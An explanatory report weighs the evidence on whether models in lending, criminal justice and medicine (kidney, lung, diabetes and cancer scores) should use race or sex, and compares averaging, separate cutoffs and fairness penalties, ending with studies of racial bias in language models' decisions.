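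They then adjusted the model so that it classified nearly equal shares of Black people and others as high-risk. Its measured accuracy fell by 31% for Black people and 4.5% for everyone else. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that lower accuracy, when measured against a biased record, does not necessarily harm the public. This is right in principle, but predictions that differ from a biased record may still be wrong.

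In the article's own check against two years of follow-up records, the adjustment raised the number of false positives among Black people from 107 to 250. The article defines a false positive as someone wrongly rated high-risk, which would mean that the adjustment more than doubled the number of Black people wrongly flagged. Yet it takes the results to show that low-risk people would rarely be flagged, so either the labels or the interpretation must be mistaken.

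None of this compares a recidivism model that includes race with one that does not. Until someone makes that comparison with a better measure of offending than arrests, the evidence from criminal justice supports including sex but does not settle whether to include race.

### The direction and size of the effects

When everyone faces the same cutoff, more accurate predictions work against a group whose outcomes the blind model predicts too favorably, as it did for Black borrowers. The table shows the effect of *including* the attribute, so it reverses the reported effects from studies that removed the attribute.

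| Study | Attribute | Effect on accuracy or performance | Effect on groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coots and colleagues, personal loans | Race and gender | AUC from 0.665 to 0.667 | Approvals: Black applicants −3 points, women +1.5, men −0.5. Interest rates: Black borrowers +0.8 points, men +0.3 |
| Kelley and colleagues, online loans | Gender | Slightly higher profit | Substantially less gender discrimination |
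| Samad and colleagues, mortgages | Race | Little change for most model types, measured against lenders' decisions | Often fewer denials of Black applicants |
| Yu and colleagues, college dropout | Gender, minority status, first generation, financial need | +0.2 points online, none on campus | No significant change in error gaps; groups with higher dropout rates ranked slightly less at risk |
| Lee, Harvey and colleagues, admissions ranking | Race | No meaningful change in academic merit | More diverse top-ranked pool; less arbitrary ranking for most applicants |
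| *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, reoffending | Sex | Better calibration for both sexes | Women's risk equal to that of men scoring about two points lower on COMPAS's ten-point scale |

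## What happened when medicine used race and then removed it

American doctors used race openly in their formulas for decades and have since dropped it from many of them. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the US health-policy research organisation KFF, describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools. The results of using race and of leaving it out have both been mixed. A race term in the kidney equation delayed transplant eligibility for some Black patients, whereas a diabetes score without race misses some Asian patients who would benefit from a test.

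### The race term in the kidney equation

The usual measure of kidney function is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Doctors can measure it by giving the patient a substance such as iothalamate and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, but this takes hours, so they usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. Muscular people have more creatinine at the same level of kidney function, so the equations for estimating GFR also use age and sex.

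Until 2021 the standard US equations also included race. Studies from the 1990s had found higher creatinine in Black participants, which researchers attributed to greater average muscle mass. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, a medical trade press article, describes that explanation as a misconception and a stereotype. The equations raised every Black patient's estimate by a fixed percentage. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration* gives the increase as 21.2% for the older equation, MDRD, and 15.9% for its successor, CKD-EPI.

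A higher GFR means healthier kidneys, so the race term made Black patients look less ill. This affected access to transplants, because a US patient who has not started dialysis can begin to build up waiting time only when their GFR falls to 20 or below. For example, two patients of the same age and sex with the same creatinine might both have an estimate of 18 without a race term. If one of them is Black, CKD-EPI multiplies that patient's 18 by 1.159 and gives 20.9, so that patient doesn't qualify and the other does. The term had the same effect on every Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been between about 17.3 and 20.

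Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, estimated how long the race term delayed eligibility for the kidney transplant waiting list. They used yearly blood results from 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease to calculate GFR with and without the term. The median time from joining the study to a GFR below 20, when patients could qualify for the list, was 13.9 years with the term and 12.0 years without it. The study did not observe whether anyone would have joined the list sooner without the term.

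Removing the race term made the estimates more accurate at some levels of kidney function and less accurate at others. Zelnick and colleagues had direct measurements between 15 and 45 for 311 participants. On average, the estimate with the term was 3.1 too high and the estimate without it was 1.7 too low. At measured values of 20 to 25, just above the transplant cutoff, the estimate with the term was 5.1 too high and the one without it was 1.3 too high. At 40 to 45, the estimate with the term was almost exactly right and the one without it was 5.9 too low. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because any noisy estimate tends to be too high for people with low measured values and too low for people with high ones. Still, the estimate with the race term seems to have been least accurate near the cutoff, where it affected whether a patient could get a transplant.

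### The 2021 equation

A laboratory can remove race by deleting the race term, which treats everyone as the old equation treated non-Black patients. Statisticians can instead refit the equation to people of all races together, which produces a compromise between the groups. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues refitted it in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, and the main US kidney organisations recommended the new creatinine equation in 2021.

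As Physician's Weekly reported, the old equation overestimated GFR by a median of 3.7 in Black participants and 0.5 in everyone else, while the new equation underestimates it in Black participants and overestimates it in others. The old race term was therefore too large, but the underestimates after its removal suggest that the best value for it in a creatinine equation was not zero. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes another study, by Hsu and colleagues, in which leaving out race increased bias and reduced accuracy even after the researchers accounted for other influences on creatinine.

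Using a different blood test works better than either keeping or removing race. In Hsu's study, race did not affect the accuracy of equations that use cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys clear from the blood. Inker and colleagues found that a race-free equation with both creatinine and cystatin C was more accurate than a race-free equation with either one alone, and left smaller differences between the groups. But cystatin C alone overestimated GFR by 5.6 in the Zelnick cohort, and Black patients would have qualified for a transplant no sooner than they did with the race term.

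*Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit* cites a projection that the new creatinine equation will increase kidney disease diagnoses by 11% among Black adults and reduce them by 20% among non-Black adults. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects that 5.51 million non-Black adults stand to lose their diagnosis. Williams also argues that the old equation gave Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR the same treatment advice. The old equation's errors, 3.7 for Black patients and 0.5 for non-Black patients, count against that second claim. The seriousness of the first objection depends on how many of the 5.51 million actually have kidney disease, since the rest would lose only an incorrect diagnosis.

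Outside the US, the switch may matter less. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the equations in 21,617 people in Amsterdam. The new equation identified modestly more kidney disease among people of African ancestry, and estimates of cardiovascular risk hardly changed.

### Giving back the waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, barred race-based estimates of kidney function on 27 July 2022. *Six-month monitoring report for OPTN race-neutral eGFR calculations requirement now available*, a notice from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, shows almost no immediate effect. Programmes added 6,629 Black candidates to the kidney list in the first six months, compared with 6,605 before the change, and the number of transplants did not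 change much either.

A second policy went further and, from 5 January 2023, allowed programmes to backdate a Black candidate's waiting time, according to SRTR, the national transplant registry. Programmes had to document an old result that was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or below without it. This correction also used race, because OPTN rules limit it to candidates registered as Black or African American.

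Mass General Brigham's press release *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, on a 2026 study by its researchers and others, links this policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. HealthDay reports that the study covered 181,314 candidates, of whom 21,119 had waiting time restored by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years, close to the 1.9-year delay that Zelnick and colleagues had calculated. The total was 51,061 years, an average of 2.4 each, so some people had lost far more than the median.

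The study compares transplant rates before and after the policy, so other changes during those years may explain part of the increase. Because the people who gained were already on the list, it is also evidence more about the harm done by the old race term than about the quality of the new equation. HCPLive reports that the increase has since levelled off. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive that the policy made up for past harm and that getting onto the list remains the obstacle. He added that transplants for other races did not fall. However, anyone who moves up the list still moves ahead of someone else.

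Missing records kept many patients from regaining waiting time for a kidney transplant. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes a transplant centre where 274 Black patients were eligible to have their waiting time corrected. Only 109 received a correction, including one who regained 21 years, and 104 had no suitable laboratory results on file.

### When a lower estimate hurts

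Doctors also use GFR to decide doses, because weak kidneys clear many drugs slowly. A lower estimate can therefore keep a patient from getting treatment. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes simulations by Casal and colleagues using data from 340 Black patients in early-stage cancer trials. When they removed the race term from the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, the number of patients who would have been ineligible for a drug or had their dose adjusted rose by 61% to 163%, depending on which of ten drugs they considered. For some drugs, the recommendation changed for up to 18% of patients.

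The 2021 equation should have a smaller effect, because it lowers Black patients' estimates by less than deleting the term does. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* tested that equation on diabetes drugs, using 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones, and found a minimal effect on doses and eligibility. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of US pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide switch to race-free estimates for medication decisions.

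Whether a lower dose is harmful depends on the patient's actual GFR. The patient was at risk of a toxic dose if the old estimate was too high, but may now get too little of a cancer drug for it to work if the new estimate is too low.

### Lung function

In a lung test, the patient blows into a machine, and the doctor compares the volume with what a healthy person of the same age, height and sex would produce. Many laboratories also adjusted the expected volume for race, setting it lower for Black patients. Suppose a Black patient blows 3.0 litres, and the expected volume is 4.0 litres by a standard used for all races but 3.5 by the race-adjusted one. The result is 75% of the expected volume by the first standard and 86% by the second. If the doctor investigates only results under 80%, the race adjustment could keep this patient from getting a diagnosis.

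*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* says that doctors disproportionately failed to diagnose lung disease in Black patients, and that an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 that race should not be used in interpreting lung function tests. The change most helps Black patients whose illness was missed under the old standard, who can get treatment sooner and perhaps disability payments. But a lower reading can harm Black patients with healthy lungs, because a surgeon may refuse to remove a tumour if their lungs look too weak, and an employer may turn them down for physically demanding work. If the new standard is an average across races, the expected lung function for white patients is also lower than before, so some of them will lose a diagnosis.

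### Cancer and diabetes scores without race

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues built models of diabetes risk using a US health survey of about 18,000 adults that included laboratory tests. Screening is worthwhile for people whose risk is above roughly 1.5%. A model that uses only age and body mass index (BMI) estimates a risk of about 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, so the patient would not be screened, although the true rate among such patients is close to 2%. It estimates a risk of 1.9% for a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5, who would be screened even though the true rate is 1.3%. Overall, this model would miss nearly 14% of Asian patients who would benefit from screening and needlessly screen about 9% of white patients.

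Including race in a model can also correct for bad records. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) discusses family history of colorectal cancer, which can be incomplete because patients don't know it or doctors don't ask about it. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found, in the records of 522,105 primary-care patients, that the completeness of family histories differed by race, ethnicity and language.

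Zink and colleagues used data on 77,836 adults, mostly from community health centres in the American South. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history (5.9% compared with 8.4%), even though they were slightly more likely to develop the cancer within ten years. A reported history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer among white participants and with no difference among Black participants. The race-blind model had to use one figure for both groups, so it raised the predicted odds by 26% for everyone with a reported history. The race-aware model used a separate figure for each group, and it also raised the predicted risk for Black participants without a reported history.

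When Zink and colleagues picked the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 66.1% were Black under the blind model and 74.4% under the race-aware one, compared with 69.1% of the whole sample. The race-aware model barely improved the ranking among Black participants (the AUC rose from 0.608 to 0.611). That makes sense, because only 6% of them reported a family history, so the model had few people to reorder. Most of the change in who counts as high-risk seems to come from the model predicting higher risk for Black participants generally, which may reflect poorer access to screening and other factors besides bad records.

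*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) supports including race less clearly than is often assumed. The researchers followed 4,230 patients of a Californian health system who had had surgery for colorectal cancer. They fitted a model without race, one that included race and let its effect vary with the stage of the cancer, and two more flexible models. Patients with a predicted risk of recurrence above 5% would get closer monitoring.

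| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer returned within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Recurrences missed, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False alarms, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
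| Net benefit, without race | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Net benefit, with race | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. It caught more recurrences in every minority group and improved calibration for Black patients. But it reduced net benefit for Black patients, for white patients and for the sample as a whole, where net benefit fell from 65.4% to 64.6%. Net benefit weighs recurrences caught against unnecessary monitoring, as a share of the most that any model could achieve. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone closely would have scored 67.5%, better than any of the models.

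These differences are based on few people. About 60 of the 490 patients in the last column had a recurrence, so the drop in missed cases from 10.0% to 1.6% amounts to roughly five patients. The two more flexible models did worse overall, probably because the groups were too small for them. The researchers also identified recurrences from diagnosis codes and use of care, so they could have undercounted recurrences in people who get less care, the same problem that biased the health-cost algorithm.

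### What a changed decision is worth

A model can be badly miscalibrated for a group and still give most of its members the right advice. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, put a value on the advice that changes. They assume that finding a case of diabetes is worth 70 times as much as a screening test costs. If a test costs $100, including the patient's time, the net value of screening someone is

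risk × $7,000 − $100.

That comes to a gain of $40 for the Asian patient with a true risk of 2% and a loss of $9 for the white patient with a true risk of 1.3%. The blind model gets both decisions wrong, but neither mistake costs much on average, because people close to the cutoff have little to gain or lose from a test. The missed test still matters a lot for the two in every hundred such Asian patients who do have diabetes.

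Most patients are not near the cutoff, so the blind and race-aware models give the same recommendation to 84% of Asian, 93% of white, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black patients. Including race is therefore worth about $1.50 per person on average. Asian patients gain nearly $8 each and white patients $1.60, while Black and Hispanic patients gain about five cents. Across 200 million adults, the total would still be $300 million.

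In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for three other diseases. One unit of benefit in the table is the value, before costs, of treating or screening one person who has the disease or would develop it.

| Decision | Risk cutoff | Same decision with or without race | Benefit of the blind model per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from including race |
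|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for cardiovascular disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| CT scans for lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

Coots and colleagues assumed that the existing race-aware models were correct, and made blind versions by averaging those models' predictions over race. A properly designed blind model with better inputs might well lose even less. But they also gave every detected case the same value, and including race would be worth more if early treatment helped some groups more than others.

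The gains are small because doctors set these cutoffs where the benefits of treatment just equal its drawbacks. The gains are larger when treatment is scarce. Suppose a health system can afford statins only for people with a risk above 12%, though anyone above 7.5% would benefit. In the units of the table, treating someone with a risk of 8% is worth 0.08 − 0.075 = 0.005. If a blind score wrongly puts a patient with a risk of 13% just below the new cutoff, that patient misses treatment worth 0.13 − 0.075 = 0.055, eleven times as much. In this scenario, Coots and colleagues estimate that including race would be worth about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients. Without scarcity, no group gains more than 17 for any of the three diseases.

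A transplant list is rationed in this way, which helps explain why an error of a few points in GFR could make people wait years longer. For ordinary screening, Coots and colleagues think the benefit of using race may be too small to justify the practice if, for instance, it reduces patients' trust in doctors. That seems right for Black and Hispanic patients in the diabetes example, but less clearly right for Asian patients, who get most of the benefit.

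### Why the cases come out differently

In the kidney equation, race corrects a measurement. GFR describes how the patient's kidneys work now, so researchers can check the correction against direct measurements, and a doctor facing an important decision can order a better test that doesn't use race. In the cancer models, race helps to predict future illness, which nobody can measure yet. Manski (2021) argues in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* that such a prediction needs no causal explanation. If race helps to predict illness, using it helps the patient, though knowing more about the patient's DNA and surroundings might make race unnecessary.

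Some developers have tried to find that extra information. *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* reports that the American Heart Association replaced race in its heart-risk calculator with kidney disease, diabetes severity and a measure of social deprivation, while Singapore's guidelines still use ethnicity. But in the diabetes data, the blind model was still miscalibrated by race after adding ten more inputs, including waist size, income and family history.

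In lung testing, race changes the threshold for a normal result, so the cause of the racial difference in test results matters. If Black people in the reference sample had smaller lung volumes partly because they had breathed dirtier air, a standard based on them would count the damage as normal. Fitting the sample more accurately would not fix this, because the sample cannot show how well those people's lungs would have worked in cleaner air.

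Who gains also depends on which decision the estimate informs. A higher diabetes risk score leads to a blood test, so correcting a score that is too low helps the patient, whereas in lending a higher risk score leads to a refusal. A higher GFR estimate delays a transplant but can allow a full dose of a cancer drug, and a hospital normally reports one estimate for both purposes. No adjustment to that estimate can favour Black patients in every decision, so the sensible aim is to make it as accurate as possible for each patient, which at present usually means adding cystatin C.

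## Choosing where the attribute enters: training, prediction, cutoff or none

Once a developer has checked the outcome data and compared models with and without race, they still have to decide where to use race, if anywhere. There are six main options:

1. Leave race out.
2. Leave race out and remove its proxies too.
3. Use race in training, then score everyone at the population average for race.
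4. Use each person's race in their score, with one cutoff for everybody.
5. Use race in the score and set a separate cutoff for each group.
6. Penalize gaps between groups during training, but hide race from the finished model.

### Leaving race out

The developer deletes the race column, fits the model to the remaining inputs and applies one cutoff. Applicants with identical files get the same score, and nobody needs an applicant's race except to audit the results. Some groups also do better this way, as Black borrowers did on the loan platform.

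The costs are the miscalibration and misordering described earlier, some of which arises because the model gives proxies such as postcode too much weight.

### Removing proxies as well

To prevent this, a developer can look for proxies and delete them. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, give algorithms for finding them. They count part of a model as a proxy if it correlates closely with the protected attribute and influences the model's output. Little is lost by deleting an input that carries almost no information about the outcome beyond what it reveals about race.

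Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, examined models that predict whether New York City defendants will miss a court date, and concluded that real data probably contain no inputs completely uncorrelated with race. A developer who deleted every correlated input would have nothing left to predict with, so in practice someone has to choose which ones to delete, and deleting those may not reduce disparities much. *Big Data and Discrimination* reports a simulation with real mortgage data in which restricting a pricing algorithm's inputs sometimes had little effect on disparities and sometimes widened the price gaps.

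The best measurement of how far race can be removed from text comes from California, where prosecutors must make a first charging decision from a police report without explicit mentions of race, names or skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a program they built that redacts these reports with a language model. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. A person makes the charging decision, but a developer who feeds text to a model faces the same problem of hidden clues to race.

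The program is good at the task the state set. In a test on 1,067 reports from across the US, redaction cut the share containing at least one forbidden item from 98.2% to 3.3%. The first version was much worse, partly because it missed police abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man.

Walia and colleagues then tested whether a reader could still guess the arrested person's race. They had a language model rate 1,445 reports for many kinds of clue, such as names, places, clothing and ways of speaking. They fitted a statistical model to predict from these ratings whether the person is white. The AUC here compares white and non-white arrestees from the same county.

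| Information available | AUC for guessing race |
|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 0.821 |
| What remains after the redactions California requires | 0.702 |
| What remains after bc2 also removes locations, hair and eye colour | 0.627 |
| Only the county's demographics, the alleged offences and basic features of the text | 0.529 |

A prosecutor has to know the county and the alleged offence, so 0.529 is a realistic minimum. Relative to that minimum, the state's rule removes about two-fifths of the racial information, and bc2 removes about two-thirds. These figures assume that redaction works perfectly, because the researchers dropped whole categories of clues from the guessing model instead of giving it redacted reports. Experienced prosecutors may also guess race better or worse than software does.

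Some clues to race have to stay because a prosecutor needs them to judge the case, as with a victim's exact words. Redaction also can't stop a prosecutor from assuming that a defendant of unknown race belongs to whichever group makes up most of the county's cases. The trade-off is probably worse for a lender, since an address seldom matters to whether somebody committed an assault but may well help predict repayment.

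### Training with race, then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to use inputs that are correlated with race without letting them stand in for race. The developer first trains the model with race included, so that the weight on every other input reflects how it relates to the outcome among people of the same race. To score a new applicant, the developer calculates the score that person would get as a member of each racial group and averages these scores, weighted by each group's share of the population, so the applicant's own race has no effect.

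Suppose a college has these applicants:

| Group | File | Applicants | Share who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | X | 600 | 80% |
| Majority | Y | 200 | 70% |
| Minority | X | 50 | 50% |
| Minority | Y | 150 | 40% |

Within each group, applicants with X succeed 10 percentage points more often than applicants with Y. A race-blind model exaggerates this difference. Of the 650 applicants with X, 505 succeed, so the model scores them at 0.78. Of the 350 with Y, 200 succeed, so it scores them at 0.57. The gap is 0.21, about twice the difference within each group, because X also indicates that an applicant probably belongs to the majority.

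Yang and Dobbie call the excess a "proxy effect", and a standard formula gives its size:

blind gap = gap within groups + effect of race × difference in racial make-up.

Majority applicants succeed 30 percentage points more often than minority applicants with the same file. Majority applicants make up 92% of applicants with X and 57% of those with Y, a difference of 35 points. The blind gap is therefore 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.35, or about 0.21.

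The majority makes up 80% of all applicants, so averaging gives

score for X = 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74,

score for Y = 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64.

The gap between X and Y is now 0.10, as it is within each group. Averaging also halves the difference between the groups' mean scores, from 0.10 under the blind model to 0.05. The majority's mean falls from 0.73 to 0.715, and the minority's rises from 0.62 to 0.665. The 0.10 difference is calculated before the means are rounded.

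Neither model is calibrated by group. The true success rates are 77.5% for the majority and 42.5% for the minority, so both models greatly understate the difference. The averaged scores are 6 points too low for every majority applicant and 24 points too high for every minority applicant. The blind model's errors also depend on the file. Its scores for minority applicants are 28 points too high with X and 17 points too high with Y. Averaging also makes the scores miscalibrated for the pool as a whole, since 78% of all applicants with X succeed but their score is 0.74.

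The main attraction of averaging is that its error is the same for every member of a group, so it doesn't change the ranking within that group. Suppose half of each type of applicant have won a prize, and prize-winners in both groups succeed 15 points more often than others with the same file. A prize is then worth more than an X within each group. The averaged model ranks applicants accordingly, but the blind model wrongly ranks applicants with X and no prize above prize-winners with Y in both groups.

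The order is right only because the inputs predict the outcome in the same way in each group. In the first college example, they did not. Averaging there gives 0.74 for X and 0.62 for Y, the same as the blind scores, so the minority ranking is still reversed. The method removes what an input reveals about race, but it cannot account for an input that predicts the outcome differently in each group.

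Insurance pricing has a version of the same idea. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes a "discrimination-free price" that averages over the protected attribute, using the groups' population shares or another distribution the insurer can justify. The choice of distribution can matter. In the first college example, weighting the two groups equally would give X and Y the same score of 0.65.

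Yang and Dobbie also propose a variant that fits the model to white people only and applies it to everyone. They tried both methods on 264,379 Black and white men whom New York City courts released before trial between 2008 and 2013. The table shows what they estimate would happen if the city released the half with the lowest predicted risk of missing a court date.

| | Race-aware | Race-blind | Averaged | Fitted to white men only |
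|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of those released | 63.6% | 69.5% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| Share of those released who miss court | 8.35% | 8.38% | 8.40% | 8.42% |

Hiding race from the model has a much larger effect than averaging, which adds less than one percentage point to the Black share. Still, Yang and Dobbie estimate that if the city had used averaging instead of the blind model over those years, it would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants, with only 76 more missed appearances. At a fixed release rate, about as many white defendants would have stayed in jail instead. The models differ little in accuracy, partly because none is very accurate. Even the race-aware model explains only 4.5% of the variation in who misses court.

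The argument for fitting the model only to white people is that police bias may have distorted the records of Black defendants. This helps if the bias is in the outcome, such as rearrest, because the model is not fitted to the distorted outcomes. If the bias is in the inputs, fitting this way can do harm. In the earlier example of false arrests, a model fitted to white residents would add 4 points of risk for every arrest, false or not, and give Black residents an average risk of 18%. That is further from the true average of 14% than the blind model's 15%.

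The New York results suggest that some inputs predict risk differently in each group. A property charge raises the predicted risk of missing court by 2.6 points in the model fitted to white men, but lowers it by 1.3 points in the race-aware model fitted to everyone. A model fitted only to white men probably ranks some Black defendants wrongly.

Averaging is also harder with machine learning. Yang and Dobbie discuss an objection from the legal scholar Talia Gillis, who used a lasso, a type of regression that drops unhelpful inputs. The lasso kept race in some random samples of the training data and dropped it in others, so the averaged scores depended on chance. Yang and Dobbie reply that a developer can first remove each input's association with race and then train on the adjusted inputs. But adjusting a new applicant's inputs this way seems to require knowing the applicant's race, which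 the method was meant to avoid.

### Using race in the score, with one cutoff or several

Scores that use race can be accurate for each group, as Coots and colleagues found for loans. But with a single cutoff, a group whose members have worse outcomes than others with the same inputs may lose most of its places. Separate cutoffs for each group prevent this, and in theory they sacrifice fewer successes than any other way of preventing it.

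The college with the prizes shows how the options compare. It has 500 places for its 1,000 applicants, and it breaks ties by lottery.

| Method | Minority students | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind, one cutoff | 38 | 399.7 |
| Averaged, one cutoff | 100 | 390.0 |
| Race-aware, one cutoff | 0 | 412.5 |
| Race-aware, cutoffs set to admit 38 minority students | 38 | 405.5 |
| Race-aware, cutoffs set to admit 100 minority students | 100 | 390.0 |

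The blind model produces about six fewer successes than a race-aware model that admits the same number of minority students. The averaged model has no such shortfall and admits the same class as the last row, which is everyone with a prize. But a college that uses averaging gets 100 minority students even if it wants 50 or 150, while separate cutoffs let it choose the number.

Separate cutoffs don't require a new model. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) describes a fairness correction that developers can apply to an existing score, which is useful for an organisation that buys its scores from someone else. The organisation still has to know each person's group when it makes the decision.

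Choosing the cutoffs is harder, and equal selection rates can be a poor target. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues return to diabetes screening, which benefits anyone with a risk above 1.5%. By that standard, doctors should screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. Screening 85% of each group would mean a cutoff of about 2.5% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a helpful test, and some white patients would have one that isn't worth the trouble. Equalizing the share of diabetes cases that doctors miss leads to nearly the same cutoffs and the same harm.

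Separate cutoffs make more sense when resources are limited. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city that can spend $10,000 on rides to court for 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents. Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse, as in Boston, so their rides cost more. Spending the money purely to increase attendance gets 730 more people to court and gives Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half of the rides gets 710 more people to court. A city council can reasonably debate whether the equal split is worth 20 fewer appearances, whereas in the screening example nobody gains when a patient misses a useful test.

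### Penalizing gaps while hiding race

A developer who wants to narrow the gap between groups, but cannot use race when making decisions, may build the goal into training. Training normally looks for the model with the smallest prediction errors. Here it minimizes

prediction errors + *λ* × gap between groups,

where a larger *λ* puts more emphasis on closing the gap. Training uses everyone's race to measure the gap, but the finished model never receives it.

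Lipton and colleagues call such methods "disparate learning processes" and object that they bring race back in through other inputs. A model that doesn't have group membership as an input can help the disadvantaged group only by favoring traits its members tend to share. If the other inputs completely reveal group membership, a flexible enough model can infer it and treat the groups differently, just as it could if membership were an input. If they only partly reveal it, the model helps people who resemble the typical member of the group and may hurt members who don't.

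Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which employers had hired purely on work experience. Men had more experience, and women had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. A penalty method applied to these data produced a model that hired men and women at nearly equal rates, but by rewarding long hair. Several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience lost jobs they would have got before, and some long-haired men with little experience gained jobs.

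Because no employer would knowingly score hair length, the researchers also used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at almost equal rates, so the researchers simulated discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. On the half of the data held back for testing, the penalty led to 43 new rejections. Five were women, whose files resembled those of typical male applicants. The number is small and the discrimination was artificial, but a penalty meant to help women caused these five to be rejected.

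The penalty also did less for women overall than separate cutoffs. Without it, the model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men, and the penalty could raise this to 77.6% at most. Separate cutoffs raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with a loss of accuracy of less than 1%. On a public dataset about incomes, the penalty lowered the women's rate from 31% to 29% of the men's, whereas separate cutoffs raised it to 53% without losing accuracy. Lipton and colleagues tested only one penalty method, and a better one might narrow these differences, but they prove that no such method can do better than the best separate cutoffs.

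*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds a worry about incentives. A penalty in computer science admissions would favour applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in male-dominated ones such as machine learning. Women who went into machine learning would be at a disadvantage, which could reinforce the pattern the university wanted to change.

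Averaging also hides race from the finished model, but it changes the model less than a strong penalty can. In the college example, it lowers the value of an X to 0.10, its value within each group. A strong enough penalty could push the value below zero, because X is more common in the majority. The model would then rank minority applicants with X below weaker minority applicants with Y. A developer who can use race only in training should therefore generally prefer averaging, unless closing the gap matters more than choosing the strongest members of each group.

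### Telling a language model someone's race

Companies can also ask a language model to judge an application written in prose. Such an application has no race column to delete, so the obvious substitute is to tell the model to ignore race.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) found that this works badly. They gave two models, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, 65 yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans and promotions. Each decision had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, and a ninth that mentioned neither gender nor race. The researchers measured how far the log-odds of a "yes" in the first eight versions were from the log-odds in the ninth.

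| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

A difference of 3.85 turns a 50% chance of "yes" into 98%. Asking the models to ignore race and gender reduced some of the average differences between groups, but moved individual answers further from the truly blind ones. Both models favoured Black people, and still did under every instruction in the table.

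Removing the information and sending the redacted text to a fresh copy of the model does work. When GPT-4.1 wrote the redactions, it never mentioned race, but it failed to remove gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of cases, depending on the instruction. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a developer should test that before relying on it.

Removing race from a model's inputs still leaves proxies for it. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked language models to set interest rates for borrowers whose race the models could infer only from an indirect clue, such as the borrower's college. When the prompt included little else besides a credit score, the models set noticeably different rates depending on the clue. The differences shrank when the prompt included income, debts and other financial details, but in three of five models they still exceeded the 13.1 basis points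 (0.131 percentage points) that an earlier study had found among human lenders.

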